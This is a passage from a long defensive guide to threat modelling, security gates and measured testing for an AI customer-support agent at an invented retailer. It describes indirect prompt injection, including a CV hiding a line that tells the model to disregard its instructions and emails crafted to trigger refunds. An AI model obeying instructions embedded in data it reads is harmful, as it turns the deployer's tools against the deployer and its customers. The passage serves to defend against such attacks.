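# Threat modelling, security gates and measured reporting across the life of an AI application

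## What does it mean to secure an AI application throughout its life?

An AI application is software that uses an AI model for part of its work, together with the prompts (the text that goes to the model), data, tools and permissions around it. An application that also chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records, is an agent. Like other software, an AI application has a lifecycle of design, building, deployment, operation and eventual retirement. Securing it throughout its life means asking at each stage how an attacker could misuse it, deciding what to do about each possibility, and checking that the decision still holds when the application, the model or the attackers change.

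The example throughout is a support assistant at an invented retailer. The assistant reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up orders and drafts replies. It can also refund up to $100 without a person's approval, which makes it an agent. Another company owns and hosts the model that the assistant calls over the internet, so the retailer never holds a copy.

That arrangement involves up to three organisations: the model provider, the application builder and the deployer, which puts the application to use. Here the retailer is both builder and deployer. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division. This guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that the customer reach an agreement on which party is responsible for each security practice.

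### The basic vocabulary

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) distinguishes three terms that newcomers tend to confuse. A threat is a possible event, malicious or otherwise, that would harm something in the system. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the event possible. An attack is what a malicious person does to exploit the weakness. For the support assistant, one threat is that the retailer pays a refund it does not owe. The vulnerability might be a refund tool that accepts any order number the model supplies, and the attack might be an email written to make the model supply one.

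A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. The $100 ceiling is a control because it limits the loss from any single bad refund, though not the number of bad refunds. A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong through attack or misuse, and what the team will do about it. Much of the effort goes into trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has an obvious trust boundary where a stranger's email enters the prompt, and a less obvious one where the model's output reaches the refund tool. The team records its findings in a threat register, which lists each threat with its owner, control, test and residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place and that someone has accepted.

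A security gate is a decision point at which a change proceeds only if stated evidence meets a stated threshold. The term covers two different things. Route Fifty's *How control gates can help secure the software development life cycle* (2009) describes a gate as a management decision to continue, redirect or stop a project, and says its value is that executive sponsors cannot later plead ignorance. *Deployment Gating*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes a mechanism that blocks deployment when software fails to meet set criteria. An application may well pass through both kinds. If a change fails a gate and the business still wants it, a named person can sign a waiver, which lets the change through for a limited time and records who made the decision.

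### From repair after release to planned work

For decades, the usual way to secure software was to release it, wait for someone to break it and then fix the flaw. Lipner's 2004 slides, *The Security Development Lifecycle*, trace this "penetrate and patch" approach to the 1960s. The problem is that customers get hurt while the vendor learns where the software is weak.

Kohnfelder and Garg wanted Microsoft's product teams to look for threats earlier, so their paper introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat to apply while a product was still being designed. The paper appeared in an internal journal and wasn't publicly available for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

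Having a checklist did not mean that Microsoft used it well. After the company launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, the Windows division stopped ordinary work for February and March to look for security flaws. Steve Lipner, who helped organise the stoppage, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*) that it was chaotic and that the threat-modelling practices of the time were "immature and pretty awful".

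The stoppage crammed into a few weeks work that belonged in several phases of development. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Lipner dates to July 2004 in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, spread that work out again. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the sequence:

- A security adviser joins the product team when it sets its requirements.
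- The team models threats during design, then reviews code and runs scanning tools during implementation.
- Once the software works, the team holds a concentrated round of further review and testing.
- Two to six months before completion, a security team independent of the developers conducts a Final Security Review.
- After release, the product team responds to reports of new flaws and looks for their causes.

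Lipner and Howard write that the final review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". If the reviewers find many flaws, the earlier phases have failed, and the team should return to those phases as well as fix the flaws found.

A review that begins months before completion suits software that ships every few years, but not a web service that changes every day. Teams with faster schedules therefore moved many of the checks into the build pipeline, the automated sequence that assembles, tests and deploys each change. A pipeline can scan the code, run the security tests and block deployment when one fails, without a meeting. However, it covers less than a review because it can check only what someone has written a check for.

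According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025), few models of the development lifecycle address security in detail, so organisations usually have to add it themselves. The same holds for AI. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, proposed applying design review, threat modelling, penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system) and incident response to AI development. He also wanted developers to ask how the system itself might harm people. He adopted the information security premise that nobody can avoid every compromise, so a team has to plan for detection and response as well as prevention.

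### What AI changes

Much of the older practice still applies. The support assistant has servers, passwords and software libraries, which the retailer has to look after as it would in any other system. The difficulties arise where the application depends on the model.

A model's outputs can vary between runs, even when the input is the same. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* points out that ordinary unit tests, which compare a program's output with a single expected answer, therefore fit AI models badly, and that errors can be hard to reproduce. It suggests testing whether behaviour stays within an acceptable range. Suppose that a certain email tricks the assistant once in twenty attempts. A test that sends the email once will miss the problem nineteen times in twenty, but an attacker can keep sending it. The useful result is therefore an attack success rate, the share of attempts in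 a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that defenders can offer only statistical assurances for AI, with a large margin of uncertainty. That seems right for whatever depends on the model's output but too sweeping for a whole application, because the retailer's $100 ceiling does not vary between runs if it is enforced in ordinary code.

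Training data and weights also need the protection that code gets. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. There are far too many to inspect by hand, so tampering can go unnoticed. Google recommends treating a model as a program, since any change to it can have large and unpredictable effects. It also warns that someone who alters a training dataset can affect every model trained on it. Booth and colleagues want organisations to include weights in their secure storage for code. The retailer's model provider is responsible for most of this. But the retailer holds the assistant's prompt, and an unnoticed edit to the prompt's refund rules could change the assistant's behaviour as much as an edit to its code.

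A provider can update a hosted model without any change to the application. Google counts this as an advantage of hosting, but it can also leave the application builder with outdated test results. Suppose the retailer's assistant passes all its tests on Monday and the provider replaces the model on Tuesday. The retailer's pipeline does not run, because the retailer has changed nothing, and Monday's results apply only to the old system. Unless the provider gives notice or lets the retailer stay on a fixed version, the retailer will learn of the change only by repeating its tests on a schedule or by noticing odd behaviour in operation.

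The last difference has unsettled security engineers most. A conventional program keeps its instructions in code and treats what a customer types as data, but a language model receives instructions and data in the same text.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, works as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. Specialists call this indirect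 prompt injection because the candidate never had direct access to the recruiter's system.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them, and Google's primer compares the two. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to give priority to instructions, marking off the data, or trying to detect attacks, but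 none of these measures creates a firm boundary. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix. Both positions describe a confusion of instructions with data, so they are closer than they look. But a team that takes the comparison literally will look for a patch that does not exist.

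David C's alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Keeping hostile text away from the model then matters less than limiting what the application can do when hostile text gets through. He advises designers to imagine, as a worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the tools. For the support assistant, that means a stranger could look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100. The order lookup may be the worse of the two, because the refund cap does not limit the loss of customers' names and addresses. The most dependable controls are limits in ordinary code that do not rely on the model's output being right. Where the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the job may not be a good one for a language model.

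### The chain from threat to report

If no control fully prevents prompt injection, the retailer has to know how well each control works and whether it still works. Every threat on the register therefore needs a chain of six links: the threat itself, a control, a test of the control, a gate decision based on the test result, a monitoring signal from the live application, and a report to whoever carries the risk. The chain for one threat might look like this.

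| Link | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden text in an email causes the assistant to refund someone else's order |
| Control | Code in the refund tool checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote |
| Test | The team sends many such emails, several times each, and records the attack success rate |
| Gate decision | A new version goes live only if the rate is below a limit that the retailer fixed in advance |
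| Monitoring signal | The number of refund requests that the tool rejects each day |
| Report | The head of customer service, who bears the losses, receives the test results, the trend in rejections and any waivers |

The most common failure is probably to choose a control and never test it. Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling as the most important part of the SDL, but that a process with threat models and no follow-up, such as testing whether the countermeasures work, "would not be effective at all". At the retailer, someone could in good faith list hidden text in attachments as a threat and write in the control column that the prompt tells the model to ignore such text. If nobody then tested the assistant with such an attachment, the entry would look finished, but the retailer would know no more about its exposure than before.

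The opposite fault is harder to spot. An application might pass all two hundred of a gate's tests for offensive language, slow responses and outdated libraries, even though none of them involves a refund. Those tests may be worth running for other reasons, but passing them is no evidence about the refund threat. A team can find such gaps by tracing each test to an entry in the register and checking which entries have no test.

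Deployment also needs to depend on the results. FINOS observes that without deployment gates the other controls are "advisory only", and software with known faults can still go live. A gate assesses the application only as it is on the day the gate runs. Booth and colleagues leave the deployment and operation of AI systems outside the scope of their guidance, so a builder who followed it alone would have no plan for when the provider replaces the model. Monitoring covers that period and can give early warning, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. David C recommends logging tool calls partly because failed calls may reveal those first attempts.

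Without a report, the engineers may understand the residual risk while the head of customer service believes there is none. Route Fifty argues that gates remove "plausible deniability", but this holds only if the evidence reaches the executive. The retailer should also update the threat model with what it learns in operation. After a successful attack, the team adds or revises a threat and changes the control and test to match.

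All of this works only for threats that somebody has written down. A threat that nobody thought of has no control, test or monitoring signal, and it does not show up as a gap either, because the register has no row for it.

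## How do you threat-model an AI application, and what do the methods miss?

Threat modellers commonly work through four questions, which a group of practitioners adopted in the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Most published methods concentrate on what can go wrong, but a team can also miss a threat because it left part of the system out of its description.

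### What are we working on?

Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. The basic notation has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, processes are running code, data stores hold information, and data flows are the arrows that connect the other three. A first diagram of the support assistant might contain 26 elements.

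| Kind of element | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| 4 external entities | The customer; the support employee who checks and sends each draft reply; the model provider; the payment company |
| 4 processes | An email reader that extracts text from messages and attachments; a coordinator that assembles the prompt and passes on the model's output; the order lookup tool; the refund tool |
| 3 data stores | The order database; the prompt with its refund rules; the activity log |
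| 15 data flows | For example, from the customer to the email reader, from the coordinator to the model provider, and from the refund tool to the payment company |

The team then marks the trust boundaries. Two are already familiar, at the incoming email and at the refund tool. The diagram shows a third between the coordinator and the model provider, because customers' names and orders leave the retailer there. It also helps to trace untrusted text past the point where it enters. Once a stranger's email is part of the prompt, the model's output and the draft reply are no more trustworthy than that email.

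A diagram of the running application omits the software packages that the refund tool depends on, because the retailer's build pipeline downloads them from public repositories before any customer writes in. The retailer therefore needs a second, smaller diagram of the build process, with a trust boundary where outside packages enter. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises teams that use a pre-trained model to draw the data collection behind it, even though another company collected the data.

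### What can go wrong?

With the diagrams in hand, the team can apply STRIDE, which takes its name from the initials of its six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or system | A stranger forges a customer's address on an email about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | An intruder edits the refund rules in the prompt |
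| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and no record proves otherwise | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the log does not link the refund to an email |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees data that they should not see | A draft reply includes another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable or too expensive to run | Thousands of emails with enormous attachments stall the assistant and run up the model bill |
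| Elevation of privilege | Someone does what their permissions do not allow | Hidden text in an email makes the refund tool pay out |

In the common "per element" version of STRIDE, the analyst asks only about the categories that fit each kind of element. Processes get all six. Data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities get spoofing and repudiation. For the support assistant, that comes to 86 questions: 24 about processes, 9 about data stores, 45 about data flows and 8 about external entities. Another version, STRIDE per interaction, considers each data flow together with its sender and receiver.

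Many of the 86 questions have quick answers, but the spoofing question about the customer does not. The refund tool's ownership check works only if the retailer knows who sent the email, and a sender can forge the address. An attacker can also set a different reply address to receive answers about someone else's order. So the retailer has to authenticate the sender first and send replies only to the address on the customer's account.

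STRIDE helps less with what is new about AI. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection might consider "elevation of privilege" at length without thinking of hidden text in an attachment. The table includes that example because the attack is already well known. A provider's routine model update fits even worse, because all six categories describe someone doing something wrong.

### What the AI-specific methods add

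General-purpose checklists often miss threats specific to one field, so researchers have adapted STRIDE for cars, industrial control systems and now AI, as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues describe in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). The AI adaptations differ mainly in what the analyst lists before looking for threats.

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2021, starts from assets. The analyst lists what is valuable at each stage of a model's life, from data collection through training to deployment, and works out how each asset could fail. The analyst then identifies the threats from the security property each failure would violate, such as integrity or confidentiality. A team that listed the hosted model as an asset and asked how it could fail would probably think of an unannounced update. Von der Assen and colleagues object that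 the analyst must do all the mapping by hand, and that Mauri and Damiani tested the method on a single case without users.

Von der Assen and colleagues built ThreatFinderAI to automate some of that mapping. The user names a scenario, a key asset and the property that matters most, for example complaint handling, data and confidentiality. The user then draws the system with symbols that carry machine-readable labels for AI assets. The software reads the assets from the drawing and looks up related threats in the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The user decides which suggestions apply, and the software proposes controls for them. An optional last step estimates the residual risk in money.

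Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI by asking participants to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare platform. The participants found the tool usable, and the researchers judged that it helped them identify threats. The researchers concede that they cannot prove the experts' model was complete or correct.

ADMIn, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), starts from the attacker's side. Its name stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. The analyst works through a fixed set of attack types for each. The support assistant is most exposed through its inputs. The retailer doesn't train the model, so it can do little about attacks on the training data beyond asking the provider.

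Attackers can target more parts of an agent than of a model that only produces text. Ken Huang published MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agents, through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. At the retailer, a malicious package might enter through the agent framework and then use the permissions of the servers it runs on. A diagram that treats the assistant as one process would not show that route.

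Catalogues of known risks and attacks complement the methods. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of web security risks, publishes the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM stands for large language model), which is short enough for a team to read through in a meeting. MITRE ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, is longer and organises attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how). ATLAS is more useful for setting out the steps of an attack in order. For example, an attacker might first send harmless emails to learn how the support assistant answers, then send one with hidden instructions, and finally collect the refund. Each step gives the retailer a separate chance to notice the attack. Neither catalogue covers the fact that this assistant can pay out money, so the team has to add that itself.

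### Three methods on one company's system

There is little evidence on how well these methods work outside their inventors' own tests. A July 2026 comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is a useful exception. In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for threat-modelling techniques suited to generative AI and found 337 candidate papers. They wanted papers in English, from established venues, that started from a system's architecture and considered threats relevant to generative AI. Screening titles and abstracts left 137 papers, and reading the full texts left 8.

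They chose three of the eight methods to try: ThreatFinderAI, ADMIn, and a framework for "AI as a service" (AIaaS) by Gülen and colleagues. The AIaaS framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible controls for each group.

The test system came from a small or medium-sized company and has much in common with the support assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them against internal records and generates market reports, using models hosted by Microsoft. The diagram had 10 processes, 27 data flows, 7 data stores and 2 external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed only the four processes that use generative AI and the flows in and out of them. They then matched the threats from each method to OWASP's ten categories.

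| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
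| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

Of the nine categories that applied, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered four and the AIaaS framework covered three. No method covered the other five. Three of those five concern what happens after the model has answered. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, and misinformation means people act on a wrong answer. Excessive agency means the application gives the model more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs. At the retailer, a method with these gaps would flag the incoming email as dangerous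 but not the refund tool that an attacker would use the email to exploit.

The supply-chain row is blank for a simpler reason. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three methods offered symbols or a threat list for things like third-party libraries. This is slightly odd for ThreatFinderAI, because one of its sources, MITRE ATLAS, does list attacks through the AI supply chain. Evidently, a tool can draw on a catalogue without showing the user every relevant entry.

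Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored best on all seven dimensions, including usefulness for AI threats and the effort regular use takes. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people and the system interact, which is consistent with the blank row for excessive agency. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on finding relevant threats, perhaps because the company uses somebody else's model and ADMIn devotes a third of its structure to attacks on models.

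The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure. One wrote about data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". For regular use, they wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

The evidence is limited to one system, and the seven developers read a report of the results without applying the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP category and left a cell blank when the match was unclear. This may slightly understate the coverage of the AIaaS framework, which includes attacks that manipulate inputs to change a model's behaviour and are closely related to prompt injection. Coverage of a category also doesn't measure how many of the system's actual flaws a method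 found. The study did not test MAESTRO, so it does not show whether a method designed for agents would fill the gaps.

Even so, a team can use the blank rows straight away. After applying any method, it can go through OWASP's list and ask why any category has no threat beside it. This takes perhaps an hour and does not depend on the details of the study.

### What will we do about it?

For each threat, the retailer can remove the feature that creates it, add a control, shift some of the loss to another party by contract, or accept the risk. Removing the refund tool would eliminate the first threat below, but employees would then have to issue every refund. If the retailer keeps the tool, its register might start with these four rows.

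| Threat | Owner | Control | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1.** A hidden instruction in an email triggers a refund | Refund tool lead | Code authenticates the sender, checks that the order is theirs and enforces the $100 ceiling | Send emails with many different hidden instructions, several times each, and record the attack success rate | A customer can still obtain undeserved refunds on their own orders, up to $100 each |
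| **T2.** A reply discloses another customer's order | Customer data lead | The lookup tool returns only the authenticated sender's orders, and replies go only to the address on the account | Request other customers' orders from genuine and forged addresses, and inspect the drafts and their destinations | Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox can read about that customer's orders |
| **T3.** The provider changes the model | Assistant engineering lead | The retailer stays on a fixed model version where it can, and the contract requires notice of changes | Switch versions in a test environment and confirm that the change raises an alert and starts the T1 and T2 tests | Behaviour may change without notice between scheduled tests |
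| **T4.** An attacker compromises a software package that a tool uses | Platform security lead | The build accepts only approved versions with a matching digital fingerprint, and each tool has only the permissions it needs | Substitute an altered package and confirm that the build rejects it; try to issue a refund from the email reader | An approved version may already contain malicious code that nobody has found |

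The T1 controls stop a stranger from getting a refund on somebody else's order, but they do much less to stop a customer from getting a refund for a perfectly good pair of shoes. That customer owns the order and has authenticated honestly, so the request passes the code's checks and the decision depends on how the model applies the refund rules. The test for T1 therefore has to include emails from genuine customers about their own orders, or it will measure only the part of the threat that the code already handles.

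T4 can undo the controls for T1. A malicious package inside the refund tool runs as ordinary code on the trusted side of the boundary, where it could skip both the ownership check and the $100 ceiling. If the payment company can enforce a refund limit, the retailer should set one there too. Such dependencies are easy to overlook in a register because each row looks self-contained, so a team may want to do a quick final check for threats that would disable the controls for others.

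T3 could also raise the success rate of T1, because a well-meant update might make the assistant more likely to follow instructions, including those in an email.

The residual-risk column describes risk in words, but whoever accepts the risk may reasonably want an estimate in money. ThreatFinderAI's last step produces one. An expert gives a plausible range for the loss from one incident and another for the number of incidents, with a level of confidence in each. The software models the losses with a log-normal distribution, which allows for rare losses above the expert's maximum, and the number of incidents with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. It then simulates 100,000 outcomes and displays an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic total loss.

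That suits T2 quite well, because a leak of customer data can cost far more than anyone expected. T1 is different because each refund is capped at $100. If the refund tool lead expects between 10 and 200 undeserved refunds a year, the yearly loss is at most $1,000 to $20,000, and almost all the uncertainty is in the number of refunds. A simulation would add little to that calculation. Either way, the output is only as good as the expert's guesses, and a new application has no history to check them against.

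### Did we do a good enough job?

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) notes that there is no agreed benchmark for a threat model. Researchers have mostly compared a team's threats with a list drawn up by experts, who may disagree or overlook the same things. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite experiments by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis had covered everything.

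The best evidence on how long STRIDE takes and what it misses is old and predates applications like the support assistant. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many valid threats 57 final-year master's students found per hour using STRIDE, how many incorrect threats they listed and how many threats they overlooked. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the technique took a relatively long time and tended to miss threats. An experienced security team might do better than students. But the finding fits the way a checklist works, since it prompts people to look in certain places and they still have to recognise the threats there.

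Two later studies give a rough idea of how quickly teams find threats with STRIDE. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams using STRIDE per element spent an average of 2.27 hours and found 2.5 correct threats an hour, while teams using STRIDE per interaction spent 1.9 hours and found 3.57 an hour. Results varied so much between teams, especially with the per-interaction variant, that these averages are no reason to prefer either one. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports a similar rate from an industrial case, where a STRIDE team documented 27 threats at about 3 an hour.

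At that rate, an afternoon produces about a dozen threats. Missing detail may be a bigger problem than quantity. None of the 27 threats in the industrial case was incorrect, but 15 lacked essential information because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a vulnerability. An entry like "information disclosure in the lookup tool" applies to almost any lookup tool, and nobody could write a test from it. T2 is more useful because it includes whose data would be disclosed and to whom.

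The Dutch NCSC's *threat modeling report* (2025) found that organisations also struggle to limit the scope, obtain documentation, extend the practice to many teams and follow up systematically on the results. Many participants thought that developers needed to want to do threat modelling, and preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes. That preference conflicts somewhat with the evidence on missed threats. A light session that developers repeat after every large change may still find more threats over a year than a thorough one done once, but none of these studies tested that.

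A practical standard for the retailer's register would be that each row names an attack someone could attempt, each trust boundary has at least one threat or a written reason for having none, and someone outside the team has read the register. A register that meets this standard could still be incomplete.

### Threat models drafted by language models

Language models can now draft a threat model from a diagram, a design document or source code. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at the bank JPMorgan Chase that takes minutes, where the manual process takes weeks or months. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), released a public preview of an agent that drafts STRIDE threat models from documents or code. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, links to an account by Amazon and the travel company TUI of how TUI uses Amazon's AI service to scale threat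 modelling to more than 100 teams. He finds many of the design decisions interesting, but we would need separate evidence on the quality of the threat models.

Such tools could ease the shortage of time and expertise that limits threat modelling. Whether they do depends on how many of the threats they draft are wrong and how many real threats they miss. Most evaluations measure only one of these.

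Crossman and colleagues had Auspex draft threat models for eight real banking systems from architecture diagrams, then gave each draft to the expert who had previously modelled that system by hand. The experts called 85 of the 246 threats (35%) false positives, meaning that the threat was not real or not possible, and agreed that 142 (58%) were realistic. These judgments are not fully consistent, since for 16 threats the same expert gave both answers.

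The experts were volunteers evaluating their own employer's tool. More importantly, the evaluation did not count the threats that Auspex missed. The experts' manual models varied too much in form to serve as a comparison. The experts could also correct the STRIDE categories that Auspex assigned, and for seven of the eight systems they changed none. Crossman and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories were right. It could equally mean that the experts saw little point in correcting the labels, particularly on threats they had just rejected.

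Grofsky (2025) ran a larger evaluation of AegisShield, a tool for small organisations, using over 8,000 generated threats and 243 expert threats from 15 case studies. The generated text was easier to read and similar in meaning to the experts' text. The tool also matched 85.4% of threats to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacks on conventional systems that ATLAS is modelled on. These qualities are useful, but they don't show whether a threat applies to the system, because a fluent and correctly labelled threat can still describe a component that the system doesn't have.

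Two studies of what the tools miss point to opposite conclusions. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed worse than the people, and especially poorly on the threats that experts had found.

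Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different measure in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They took two applications containing 70 deliberate flaws in total and counted the flaws that at least one drafted threat described. Their own tool, also called ThreMoLIA, covered 65 in its best configuration, compared with 39 for Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool. The gap was widest on an AI customer-support feature, the part that most resembles the support assistant. Microsoft's tool found none of the 10 flaws there, while the best configurations of ThreMoLIA found them all.

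Because the flaws are known, this is a better test of missed threats than agreement with an expert, but it favours the language model in several ways. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, so a tool could raise its score by listing more threats. The best result on the larger application, 58 of 63 flaws, came from merging the output of two prompts, while the better prompt alone found 54. Practice applications also tend to contain textbook flaws, and the model may have seen these applications in training, although the researchers changed their names to reduce that risk. The experts in the biometric study were presumably looking for subtler threats. Together, the two results suggest that the tools are good at recalling known kinds of flaw and weaker on threats that require a close understanding of one system. Crossman and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and Adamov and colleagues used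 GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken both, so today's error rates may well be lower.

The review is still necessary, and it should start with the description that the tool worked from. In its evaluation, Auspex had only architecture diagrams. The support assistant's main diagram shows no packages, so a tool given only that diagram may never propose T4. Tools that read source code have more information, but they also read text that outsiders may have written, such as comments in a package, so they are themselves open to prompt injection.

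*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) lists several errors language models made when their only task was to assign STRIDE categories, including inventing categories and giving explanations that contradicted the label. Ordinary code can catch an invented category, but a contradictory explanation is harder for code to catch, so a person has to read it. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that keeps the language model's work separate from verification by ordinary code and saves every intermediate result for inspection.

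In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest three things for that person to check: whether a description pinpoints the design flaw and proposes a remedy, whether it argues why the threat matters, and whether it fits the system. "An attacker may exploit the AI to gain unauthorised access" meets none of these criteria. T1 would meet them all if its entry also gave the $100 ceiling and the likely number of attempts.

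With an error rate like the one in the Auspex evaluation, a reviewer at the retailer would reject about a third of the drafted threats, which is quick for someone who knows the system. Finding the missing threats takes longer, and reading the draft first may make it harder because a long, orderly list looks complete. The retailer's engineers could write down their own worst cases before opening the draft, then compare the two. They would still have to take the T1 residual risk to the head of customer service, who has to decide whether the retailer can accept it.

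## How does an identified threat become a check that can stop a release?

The threat register lists a control and a test for each threat, but a team that is behind schedule can still release a version that fails the test. To prevent that, someone has to decide in advance which result would stop a release, and then build that rule into the release process.

### The five parts of a gate

A security gate needs a trigger, evidence, a threshold, a decision-maker and a procedure for waivers. For T2, the threat that a reply discloses another customer's order, they might look like this:

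- The trigger is the event that starts the check, such as a change to the order lookup tool.
- The evidence is the result of requesting other customers' orders from genuine and forged addresses, using the exact version that the retailer wants to release.
- The threshold is the result that counts as a pass. Here the tool must return no order that belongs to anyone but the sender.
- The decision-maker applies the threshold. The build pipeline can do this for T2 because the answer is a plain yes or no.
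- The waiver procedure settles who may let a failed change through, for how long, and what happens when the time runs out.

Teams often run the gate on too few kinds of change. BSIMM15, a description of companies' software security practices that SECURITM reproduces, lists small code changes and changes to access rights among the things that must meet security conditions. At the retailer, a one-line edit to the refund rules in the prompt should have to meet them too. If support managers can edit the prompt directly in a database, the edit will bypass the pipeline and no gate will run.

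FINOS's *Testing Requirements* suggests sorting changes into classes and setting the required tests for each class, so that not every change needs every test. An updated software package might need only automated tests and a scan, while a change to how people log in might need a penetration test before release. FINOS also calls for written exit criteria for each class, including how to treat known failures. Deciding this in advance helps prevent arguments on release day about whether an old failure should count.

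Missing evidence should count as a failure. Otherwise the pipeline will treat a test that crashes halfway, or that someone has switched off to save time, the same as a test that passed.

Some decisions need a person, and Booth and colleagues suggest human review and approval for security checks beyond a risk-based threshold. The reviewer should not be the person whose work is being reviewed. The refund tool lead knows the tool best but also has the most to gain from releasing it on time.

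### Fixed answers and varying behaviour

Some checks have a fixed answer, such as whether the email reader has permission to issue refunds or whether a file's signature is valid. The same code gives the same answer to the same request in the same state, so the team can run each case once and treat any failure as a defect. The cases should cover what the tool must allow as well as what it must refuse, because a refund tool that refused everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden refunds. OWASP recommends both kinds of case in its security testing guidance and suggests merging new code only if it passes.

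Other checks measure model behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next, so the evidence is an attack success rate and the threshold is a limit on that rate. The team needs more attempts to detect a smaller rate. Even a good result leaves some chance that the next attack will work.

Where a team can choose between a limit in code and a test of whether the model follows an instruction, the limit in code is better. In the case of T1, the threat that hidden text triggers a refund, suppose the retailer relied on a prompt instruction to refund only the sender's own orders and never more than $100. If one hostile email in 200 gets past this instruction, an attacker who sends 2,000 emails can expect about ten refunds, each for whatever amount and to whatever account the attacker chooses.

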